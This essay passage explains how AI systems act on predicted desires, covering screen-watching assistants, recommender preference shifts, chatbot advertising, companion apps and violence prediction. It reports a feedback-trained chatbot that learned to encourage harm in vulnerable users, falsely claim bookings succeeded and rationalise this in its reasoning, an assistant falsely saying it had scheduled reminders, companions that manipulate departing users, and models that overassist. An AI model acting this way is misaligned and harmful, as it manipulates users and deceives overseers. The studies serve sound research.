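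### Gumbo, an assistant that watches the screen

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) combined Horvitz's rule with a fixed limit of this kind. Their General User Model (GUM) turns screenshots, emails and other records into plain sentences about a person, each with a confidence score. For example, it might infer that the user is going to a friend's wedding and, with less confidence, that they need to rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related sentences and revises them.

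Gumbo is an assistant built on this model. Whenever the model produces a new sentence about the user, Gumbo generates five suggestions. A language model then estimates the chance that each would be useful, its benefit B, the cost C of an unwanted interruption, and the cost M of failing to offer something useful. Gumbo shows a suggestion when

p > C/(B + C + M)

Including M lowers the threshold, so Gumbo interrupts more readily than it would under the simpler rule. In practice, Gumbo made too many suggestions because the rule was applied to each one separately, even though a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first. Shaikh and colleagues added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which still allows up to 480 in an eight-hour day.

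Gumbo also carries out suggestions without being asked, if doing so has no irreversible effects. For example, it can search for suit rentals and present the results, but it isn't allowed to order a suit.

To test the user model, 18 people each gave it 200 of their emails and judged a sample of the sentences it produced. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers describe the model as well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the sentence is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. But 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 from giving every sentence a confidence of 76%. In a later trial using screenshots, 79% of the sentences were accurate and the Brier score was 0.28, clearly worse than the 0.17 from a constant 79%.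 The model mostly erred by being underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident, but its confidence scores are still an unreliable basis for deciding when to act.

These tests also covered only the sentences about users. Whether Gumbo interrupts depends on estimates of p, B, C and M, which came from prompting a language model. Shaikh and colleagues do not report a similar test of these estimates.

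Five people, most of them friends of friends of the researchers, used Gumbo for five days. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of them wanted to keep Gumbo. One was impressed by a plan for their move that took account of their budget, roommate and worries. About 21% of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant got a message that Gumbo had scheduled reminders so that he could discreetly watch a basketball game during work hours, although Gumbo had no way to schedule them.

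The basketball reminders are a small example of the problem with acting on predicted wants. Gumbo correctly inferred that he wanted to watch the game, but its rule could not determine whether he would welcome the help. Shaikh and colleagues recognise the risk, joking that an accurate user model might cancel someone's meetings with their adviser to make more time for ice cream.

### Too eager to help

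Participants complained that Gumbo often offered help with things they had already done or were about to finish. Newer models also seem to offer unneeded help. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models watched a simulated student solve problems, seeing 50 more characters of the student's reasoning at a time, and could step in once with a message. They did so in 90% of cases, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help. On brain teasers, models stepped in 94% of the time, compared with 74% for people watching the same student.

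When the researchers showed the models the full reasoning and whether the answer was right, the models interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful attempts. They could evidently hold back when this information showed that help was unnecessary. Without it, they could not predict well whether the student would fail, and they treated interrupting as if it had almost no downside. Telling them to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

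The interruptions raised the student's immediate score. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But they did not reliably help with new problems of the same kind, so an assistant that counted only the immediate gain as B would overestimate the value of stepping in. The student was a language model, so the result may not carry over to people, but the models do interrupt readily.

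Designers can reduce this eagerness by having the system decide whether to speak before it decides what to say. The group-chat agent in *ProACT* (2026) first judges whether the conversation needs it, and writes a message only if it does. Speaking less often raised the share of the agent's behaviour judged appropriate from 65.2% to 89.6%.

### Brain implants that act early

Answering a question can take considerable effort for someone who uses a computer through a brain implant. A Synchron user would have to imagine another foot movement to answer each "did you mean that?" When q is that high, asking may burden the user more than the mistake it would prevent, which is a good reason to let the device act.

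Synchron's researchers say an error signal appears just before a user selects something by mistake. The company's chief executive, Tom Oxley, told Scientific American that Synchron must now decide how to use the signal. Correcting mistakes automatically would make the device faster, but the device would be acting on the user's behalf.

Whether the device should correct selections automatically depends on how often it is right. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 selections are mistakes, and that the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of correct selections. It would flag 40 mistakes and about 48 correct selections, so more than half of its corrections would undo something the user meant to do. That might be tolerable for single letters, which are easy to retype, but not for a button that sends a message or makes a payment. For those buttons, the device could briefly hold the selection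 and let the user cancel it.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes AI as adding an "interesting dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. One Neuralink volunteer, who cannot speak, has already traded some agency for speed. The chatbot Grok suggests and drafts replies for him, which helps him talk at a normal conversational pace through a synthetic voice.

In the terms of the off-switch game, Grok proposes a reply and the man approves it. But his approval may be weaker evidence of what he wants to say than it seems, because if he rejects a draft, he has to compose a reply himself, which is far slower. He may accept a roughly right draft just to keep up with the conversation, and a friend who hears it can't tell whether it is what he wanted to say or only close enough.

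### Who is the author of an early act?

Nancy Smith felt that the piano was playing itself, but she was still the author of the tune in the most important sense, because the device was carrying out her plan. A person can therefore be the author of an act without feeling that they performed it. If the decoder had misread her and played a wrong note, the people who built and tested the device would have been responsible for the device's mistake.

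Responsibility is harder to assign for acts that begin as impulses. An implant might detect a man's urge to send an angry message and send it before he is aware of the urge. The anger would be his, but he had no plan to send anything, and people often let such urges pass. If the device acted before the point of no return, about a fifth of a second before a movement, it would take away his chance to stop, so it would be unfair to blame him for not stopping. Most of the responsibility would belong to whoever decided how early the device should act.

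A user who chooses the fastest setting, knowing that it sometimes sends things too soon, accepts part of the responsibility, like someone who sends emails without rereading them. But users can only accept a risk they understand. The manufacturer can measure how often the device acts on urges that people would have dropped, while the user may never notice those urges. A manufacturer that offers the fast setting without disclosing that rate should bear most of the blame for the results.

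Asking users afterwards whether they meant an action will not always establish whether they did. Angle wonders whether people who hand over some control will feel that an action was not theirs, or come to feel that they wanted it all along. One experiment gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. When researchers used a decoder to close a paralysed man's hand, his estimate of when he had formed the intention differed by about 200 milliseconds depending on whether the hand had moved. If an outcome can change people's sense of when they formed an intention, it might also change whether they think they had one. A log of what the device detected and when it acted would help check their memory, but not whether they would have let the urge pass.

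Excusing users from everything their devices do would also be a mistake. A man who speaks through an implant needs other people to take his promises and apologies as his own. If they attributed every awkward sentence to the software, they would soon stop trusting the rest of what he said. A reasonable default is to treat the words as his, while giving him a quick way to disown a sentence he did not mean.

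## How acting on predicted desires can change or exploit them

Acting on a prediction that a person wants something can change the chance that they want it, which Horvitz's rule treats as fixed. For example, if a betting company sends the most offers to the customers it thinks most likely to bet, some of them will bet because of the offers.

### A forecast that makes itself true

A prediction is performative when its use changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this effect in machine learning. It gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

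Normally a developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. With performative predictions, people's behaviour, and therefore the data, depends on which model the company uses. Let D(θ) stand for how people behave once the company uses model θ. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals. A model θ is stable if no other model would have a lower error on D(θ), so the company has no reason to retrain it. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the behaviour it would itself produce.

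Suppose a customer left alone would bet on 10% of nights. The company's model gives the customer a score s, its estimate of the chance of a bet, and the company shows offers in proportion to s. The offers raise the true chance to

0.1 + 0.6s

The company trained the first model on data from before it made any offers, so the score starts at s = 0.10. Offers based on this score increase the customer's betting to 16% of nights. The score now looks too low, so the company retrains the model, which raises the score and leads to more offers.

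| Model | Score | Nights with a bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 16% |
| Second | 0.16 | 19.6% |
| Third | 0.196 | 21.8% |
| Fourth | 0.218 | 23.1% |
| After many rounds | 0.25 | 25% |

Once the score reaches 0.25, it matches the behaviour, and retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find the model perfectly calibrated, even though the company had made the predicted habit two and a half times as frequent.

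Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the measure of error is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. They also show that the stable model need not be optimal. In the example, the average squared error at the stable score is 0.19. The optimal model always gives a score of 0, so the company shows no offers, the customer bets on 10% of nights, and the error is only 0.10.

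That result is lucky, and it happens because rare events are easy to predict. If more powerful offers raised the chance to 0.1 + 0.85s, a score of 1 would give the lowest error. The company would show offers at full strength, the customer would bet on 95% of nights, and the error would fall to 0.05. Neither stability nor optimality depends on whether the customer is better off.

Predictions can also prevent what they predict. Suppose a support app serves someone who would otherwise bet on 40% of nights. The app sends warnings in proportion to its risk score, s, which lowers the chance of betting to 0.4 − 0.6s. Repeated retraining moves the score from 0.40 to 0.16, then to 0.30 and 0.22, until it settles at 0.25. The support app and the betting company would then have equally accurate models and customers with the same betting record, although the app's customer used to bet far more and the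 company's far less. To find out which system was helping, somebody would have to withhold messages from a random group of similar people and compare their betting with that of people who received them.

More data of the usual kind would not help, since the data a stable model produces cannot refute it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes models that shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes. Retraining does not guarantee good accuracy either, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the model with the highest error of all. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers are looking for algorithms that accurately predict the behaviour they produce. Such algorithms would solve the accuracy problem, but a company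 could achieve that accuracy by making everyone bet every night.

### Making people easier to predict

In the first example, nobody was trying to make the customer bet more. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a system will learn to change people because doing so improves its score. A news service judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers, but also by narrowing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict.

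Such an incentive can exist without affecting a system. A model that learns only from the error on its current prediction is not rewarded for making later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive and show that changing the training method can reveal it, even if the developer's stated goal stays the same.

In their simplest test, a model guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. With ordinary training, models almost never exploited this. The researchers then added a procedure that trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, exploitation became common because models that happened to make their own task easier scored well and were copied.

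The researchers also built a toy news service. Seeing an article made simulated readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. With the copying procedure, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. The procedure caused extra drift only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a developer who tested an early, weak version might not have seen it.

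Krueger and colleagues tried moving each model between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. They built the readers' susceptibility into the toy world, so the experiment can't show how easily real readers change. But it does show that when a system can influence the people it predicts, training it only for accuracy is little assurance that it won't.

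Training a recommender system for long-term engagement rewards changing users' tastes more directly, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate these shifts in taste before they release a new recommender. The method is to train a model on past users' choices, use it to simulate how tastes would develop under the new system, and compare the result with "safe" shifts. One candidate for a safe shift is how tastes would develop if people saw random recommendations, which is roughly like having no recommender.

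The comparison uses two ratings of the same content. Suppose our bettor would rate the feed 9 out of 10 after six months of betting tips, but would rate it 2 if they had spent those months without the recommender. The gap of 7 suggests that the system got its high rating by changing the bettor's tastes. In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the same tastes and scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next click. The next-click recommender also shifted tastes, and it scored 40% worse than a version with a penalty for doing so. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty will also block some harmless changes.

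*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows why it is hard to specify a better goal. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him raises the total over any period longer than two steps.

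Judging everything by Bob's original preferences fixes this case, but it fails if Bob is already a believer when the system learns what he likes, because the system would then try to keep him one. Similarly, a system that learned our bettor's preferences a week before they decided to stop would try to reverse that decision. Each of the eight possible goals that Carroll and colleagues compare either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without having solved the problem in theory.

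### What field experiments have found

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulations. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. The largest field experiments since then have mostly concerned political opinion, and they found small effects or none.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that engagement-based feeds can substantially change people's politics within weeks.

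Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found somewhat larger effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) varied how much hostile political content people saw for ten days, and their feelings about the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed made some opinions more conservative, while switching it off for people who already had it produced no comparable change. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If that is common, experiments that remove an algorithm will miss much of its earlier effects.

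These results are good evidence against the more dramatic claims that recommendations change people's opinions, but they are less reassuring about impulses. The Facebook and Instagram users' scrolling time changed far more than their beliefs did, and our bettor's problem is more like scrolling than voting. All these studies also report averages, and an average effect can be close to zero even when a few people are strongly affected.

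### A chatbot that learned whom to encourage

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a system could come to concentrate its harm on a small group. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, making well-rated replies more likely after each round of conversations.

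The conversations covered four situations. Some users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The rest either wanted help with a booking that a technical error would cause to fail or asked political questions. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views.

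Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Only the "gameable" users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

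The model learned to predict who was vulnerable, without being instructed to, because treating vulnerable users differently from others earned the highest ratings from both groups. A chatbot trained this way on people trying to give up gambling could learn to encourage a bet only in those who would be grateful for it at the time.

Such behaviour is hard to catch. If a tester poses as 100 randomly chosen users, there is a 13% chance that none of them belongs to the vulnerable 2%. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. That stopped the chatbot from lying about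 bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

The researchers also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases designed to make that difficult. A developer who read the reasoning would have seen apparent concern for the user's wellbeing.

The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users. The result depends on some real people giving high ratings to advice that harms them. Some plausibly do, but the study doesn't measure how many or how strongly. Llama-3-8B is also far weaker than current systems, though the researchers found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, and expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective. The incentive to manipulate comes from the ratings,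 so using a more capable model doesn't remove it.

### The intention economy

Williams and colleagues' chatbot exploited people to get a thumbs-up, but companies can use the same ability to make money. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that a market in people's intentions may follow the market in their attention. Advertisers now pay for someone's attention, today or next month. In the new market, they would also bid on what a person is likely to want later. An assistant might then suggest booking a cinema ticket its user had mentioned, because the user seems overworked and a cinema has paid for the suggestion.

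The University of Cambridge summarises their evidence for this market, which is mainly statements and products from technology companies. In 2023 OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention", and a Shopify executive described chatbots as a way to learn the user's intent. Nvidia's chief executive has talked about using language models to work out intention and desire. Apple's App Intents software, which connects apps to the Siri assistant, includes ways to predict what a user might do next and suggest it.

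This shows that large companies want to know what people intend. It is weak evidence that they plan to sell those intentions, because engineers also use "intent" to mean what a user is asking a program to do, which every assistant needs to know. The claims that assistants will steer conversations for paying clients and that the trade in intentions will reach elections are forecasts. Chaudhary and Penn themselves called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" when they published.

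They also believe that language models could influence what people "want to want". In Frankfurt's terms, this would change second-order desires. For example, our bettor might stop wishing to be free of the urge. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), is only partly persuaded that this is new, and points out that in 1957 Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* already described how businesses manipulate desires. Search engines have also sold intentions for years, since a person who types "hotel in Lisbon" usually intends to go there. A chatbot can learn much more, including why the person wants to get away, how sure they are and what they worry the trip will cost.

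### Adverts in the conversation

Part of the forecast has since come true. Fortune (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use conversations with its assistant to choose the adverts and recommendations people see, and that people could opt out only by not using the assistant. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* gives the example of someone who sees more hiking adverts and groups after talking about hiking. Meta said it would leave out subjects such as religion, health and political views. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* (2025), 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice.

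OpenAI began testing adverts below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several conversation turns and runs the advert auctions. If the user has personalisation switched on, past chats and stored memories can also affect which adverts appear.

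OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a common version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

Imagine that our bettor's phone assistant sold adverts this way. A casino bids $4 a click all day, and a food delivery company bids $2. At noon the estimated chance of a click is 1% for the casino and 3% for the food company, so their bids are worth 4 cents and 6 cents, and the food advert appears. At 23:40 the estimate for the casino rises to 3%, which makes its bid worth 12 cents, so the casino wins and pays $2 per click. Its advert appears at a weak moment because people click more when their resistance is low, although nobody at the casino or the assistant's developer decided to target that moment.

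OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that adverts do not influence answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that no adverts appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics. OpenAI doesn't show adverts to accounts it believes belong to under-18s. Users can switch off personalisation, pay for a plan without adverts, or avoid adverts on the free plan by accepting lower usage limits. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, partly to avoid showing adverts when users are emotionally vulnerable.

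If these limits hold, they rule out much of what Chaudhary and Penn fear, especially an assistant whose own advice advertisers can buy. But the boundary between the assistant's advice and advertising may become harder for users to see. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advert choose to talk to an agent that a business has paid for and that represents it.

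To keep adverts away from vulnerable people, a system also has to recognise who is vulnerable. A topic filter would probably miss our bettor, who might chat about football all evening without mentioning gambling.

### Low moments and long goodbyes

Companies have been able to detect when people feel low for at least a decade. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff described to an advertiser how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook responded that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to show marketers how people express themselves. The report is good evidence that staff thought this information would interest an advertiser, but it does not show that anyone used it to place an advert.

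The evidence is firmer for AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and then sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation.

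About two in five of the AI companions' replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. In separate experiments, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

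The companion does not have to predict the user's intention here, because the user has already stated it, and the reply works against it. A system that learned from the extra messages would count these conversations as successes. If it also learned which users stay when a companion seems hurt, it would in effect be predicting loneliness or guilt, though nobody had asked it to. The audit cannot show whether the companies wrote these tactics into their products or whether training for engagement produced them, but Williams and colleagues' experiment makes the second explanation plausible.

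The tactics may hurt companies in the long run, which gives them some reason to stop. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who recognised the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app and criticise it to others. But this pressure depends on users noticing the manipulation, and the most dependent users may be the least likely to complain.

### When anticipation helps the customer

Most predictions about what people will buy don't involve weak moments. Someone who orders coffee filters every two months probably wants more when the packet runs out, and a reminder saves them from having to remember. Suppose a correct delivery saves the customer ten minutes and an unwanted one takes five minutes to return. By Horvitz's rule, sending the filters unasked benefits the customer on average if the probability that they want them is above one third. The cost of the filters changes this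 threshold unless returns are free.

Relevant adverts can also help people find things they did not know to look for, and may benefit a small business that nobody would have searched for by name. OpenAI makes this argument in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and adds that adverts pay for free access to its models. It reported in March that users rarely dismissed the adverts and that its measures of trust had not fallen.

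The published results mostly measure the benefit to sellers. For example, one measurement company found that new customers made 67% of the extra purchases that ChatGPT adverts brought to a wellness brand. Those customers could have discovered something they are glad to have, or the adverts could have persuaded people who would have been just as happy without it. A survey of the same customers two months later would help to show which happened.

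A seller can time an offer without exploiting anyone. An umbrella advert, for example, sells more just before it rains because people then have more use for an umbrella. But if a betting offer sells more at 23:40, that is because the bettor is less able to refuse it. The study of everyday desires found that people act far more often on desires they do not try to resist, so a seller who could identify when people will not resist might sell several times as much without offering anything they value more.

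One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the offer would still work if the seller explained its timing. "It's about to rain" makes an umbrella more attractive, but "You usually give in around now" would put most people off, which suggests that the sale depended on buyers not knowing the reason for the timing. The test is imperfect because some people will buy anyway, and a seller could give an honest explanation in text that nobody reads.

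The defence also fails when the seller has produced the demand it claims to anticipate. In the first example, customers bet on only a tenth of nights before the offers began and now bet on a quarter. The company could truthfully say that its offers are relevant to people who bet that often, but because the offers caused the increase, the customers' present habits cannot justify sending more.

Finally, convenience is less valuable to someone who is trying not to do something. Finding a card and typing in its number is a nuisance when buying a train ticket, but for our bettor that minute may be the only pause in which to remember the decision to stop. An assistant that fills in the card details removes that pause. Laws on manipulation and personalised pricing cover some of these cases, but they will rarely cover a saved card number.

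## Intervening on predicted violence, crime and self-harm

A seller who times an offer to a weak moment wants the customer to act on an impulse, whereas police forces, hospitals and chatbot companies predict harmful acts in order to stop them. They may prevent a death, which is a much better reason to intervene than making a sale. But violence and suicide are so rare that most of the people a system flags would never have harmed themselves or anyone else.

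### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people will commit a violent attack this year, and a test correctly classifies 99% of the people who will attack and 99% of those who won't. In a city of one million, 100 people will attack, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 people flagged will attack, so the test's positive predictive value is just under 1%.

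The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test catches. The fraction in brackets is the positive likelihood ratio, and here it is 99, which is excellent. An alarm multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 99, but those odds started at about 1 to 10,000. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

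A second check helps. If a human reviewer is also right 99% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the system's, the review leaves 98 true cases and about 100 false ones. But a reviewer who reads the same messages that triggered the alarm may misread them in the same way. New information, such as a conversation with the person, is more useful than rereading those messages.

### Predicting suicide and self-harm

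Suicide prediction has the most thorough evidence. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models and found that most had good overall accuracy, but that their positive predictive value for deaths by suicide was mostly 1% or less.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 16 to 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms classified more than half of the people who later harmed or killed themselves as low risk. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so the algorithms may be less accurate than these figures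 suggest.

They also calculated how a test with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best of their pooled results, would perform in different groups over a year.

| Predicted event | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
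| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm again after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The test is equally good in every row. The rows differ in how much anyone could have predicted about the person without the test, knowing only which ward they had just left.

Predictions over a shorter period would be more useful to a doctor, but the event is less likely to happen in that time. About 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. Over four weeks, the 41% in the table falls to about 18%.

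Base rates also explain some of the high predictive values reported in this field. One study in the review used records of 600 children from emergency departments, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves, and reached a positive predictive value of 90%. The same test would have a positive predictive value of about 18% in a population where 2.1% harm themselves. A Brazilian study of children in emergency care, *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors*, reports a positive predictive value of 33.5% for suicide attempts with a much weaker test. Its figures imply that roughly one child in seven in the sample had attempted suicide. In a population with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.03% of that test's positive predictions would be correct.

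Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use these scores to decide who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Some users tell chatbots what they are thinking of doing, which gives chatbot companies evidence that hospital records lack. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible threats, and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Users who may harm themselves are directed to crisis lines and encouraged to seek help, and OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents.

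On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police at the time and decided against it. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and a human had reviewed it, but the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning". After police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered she had a second account.

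So the system detected her but failed at the later step, when people had to decide whether the messages showed a plan or only violent thoughts.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. That is only weak evidence that the criteria are better, since any sufficiently loose rule would have caught this account. To judge them, we would also need to know how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have reported to the police under the new criteria. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, which could provide that number.

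Pressure to report more has continued. The justice minister threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September, alleging that it had failed to warn the police.

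OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users, and staff must be discarding nearly all of the false alarms that any automated test would produce at this scale. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore estimate the positive predictive value of a referral. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing these figures.

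OpenAI is also adding milder responses. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Wrongly ending a chat harms the user far less than a visit from the police.

### Who pays for each mistake

OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots partly with a case from Brazil, where a 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for nearly two months. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC investigation in Ukrainian, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police believed the farmer planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June and arrested him on 19 June.

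The farmer wrote in one message that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the man had refused because of the child. If true, this describes a step towards carrying out a plan. In another message he wrote that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. This describes a desire, and someone looking for help might write the same thing.

A police chief said everything OpenAI had reported proved correct. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The farmer denies he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer left custody after 54 days without charge, wearing an electronic tag and barred from contact with the boy. According to Rijo, the lawyer also complains that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies matter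 because a reply can encourage the next message. Diniz (2026) reports that experts also stress the need to see whole conversations, in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*.

The arrest may have saved a child's life, or the farmer might never have done anything. As with the support app for gamblers, a successful warning prevents the outcome that would have confirmed it, but police cannot withhold warnings about a random half of the people suspected of planning murder to find out how many would have killed.

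When a company stays silent before a real attack, the victims and their families suffer, and everyone can later see which warning the company had. A harmless person who is reported is also harmed, and may face a search, weeks in custody or armed officers at the door, but few outsiders will ever hear of it. Lawsuits and ministers therefore push companies mainly towards reporting more.

Anthropic's reports to the San Francisco police suggest that a company may set a low threshold for going to the police when it fears for its own staff. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave police the users' identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threats.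 A company has good reason to take threats against its employees seriously, but it is badly placed to weigh that danger against the harm a report could do to a stranger. Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals, according to a consultant's commentary, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

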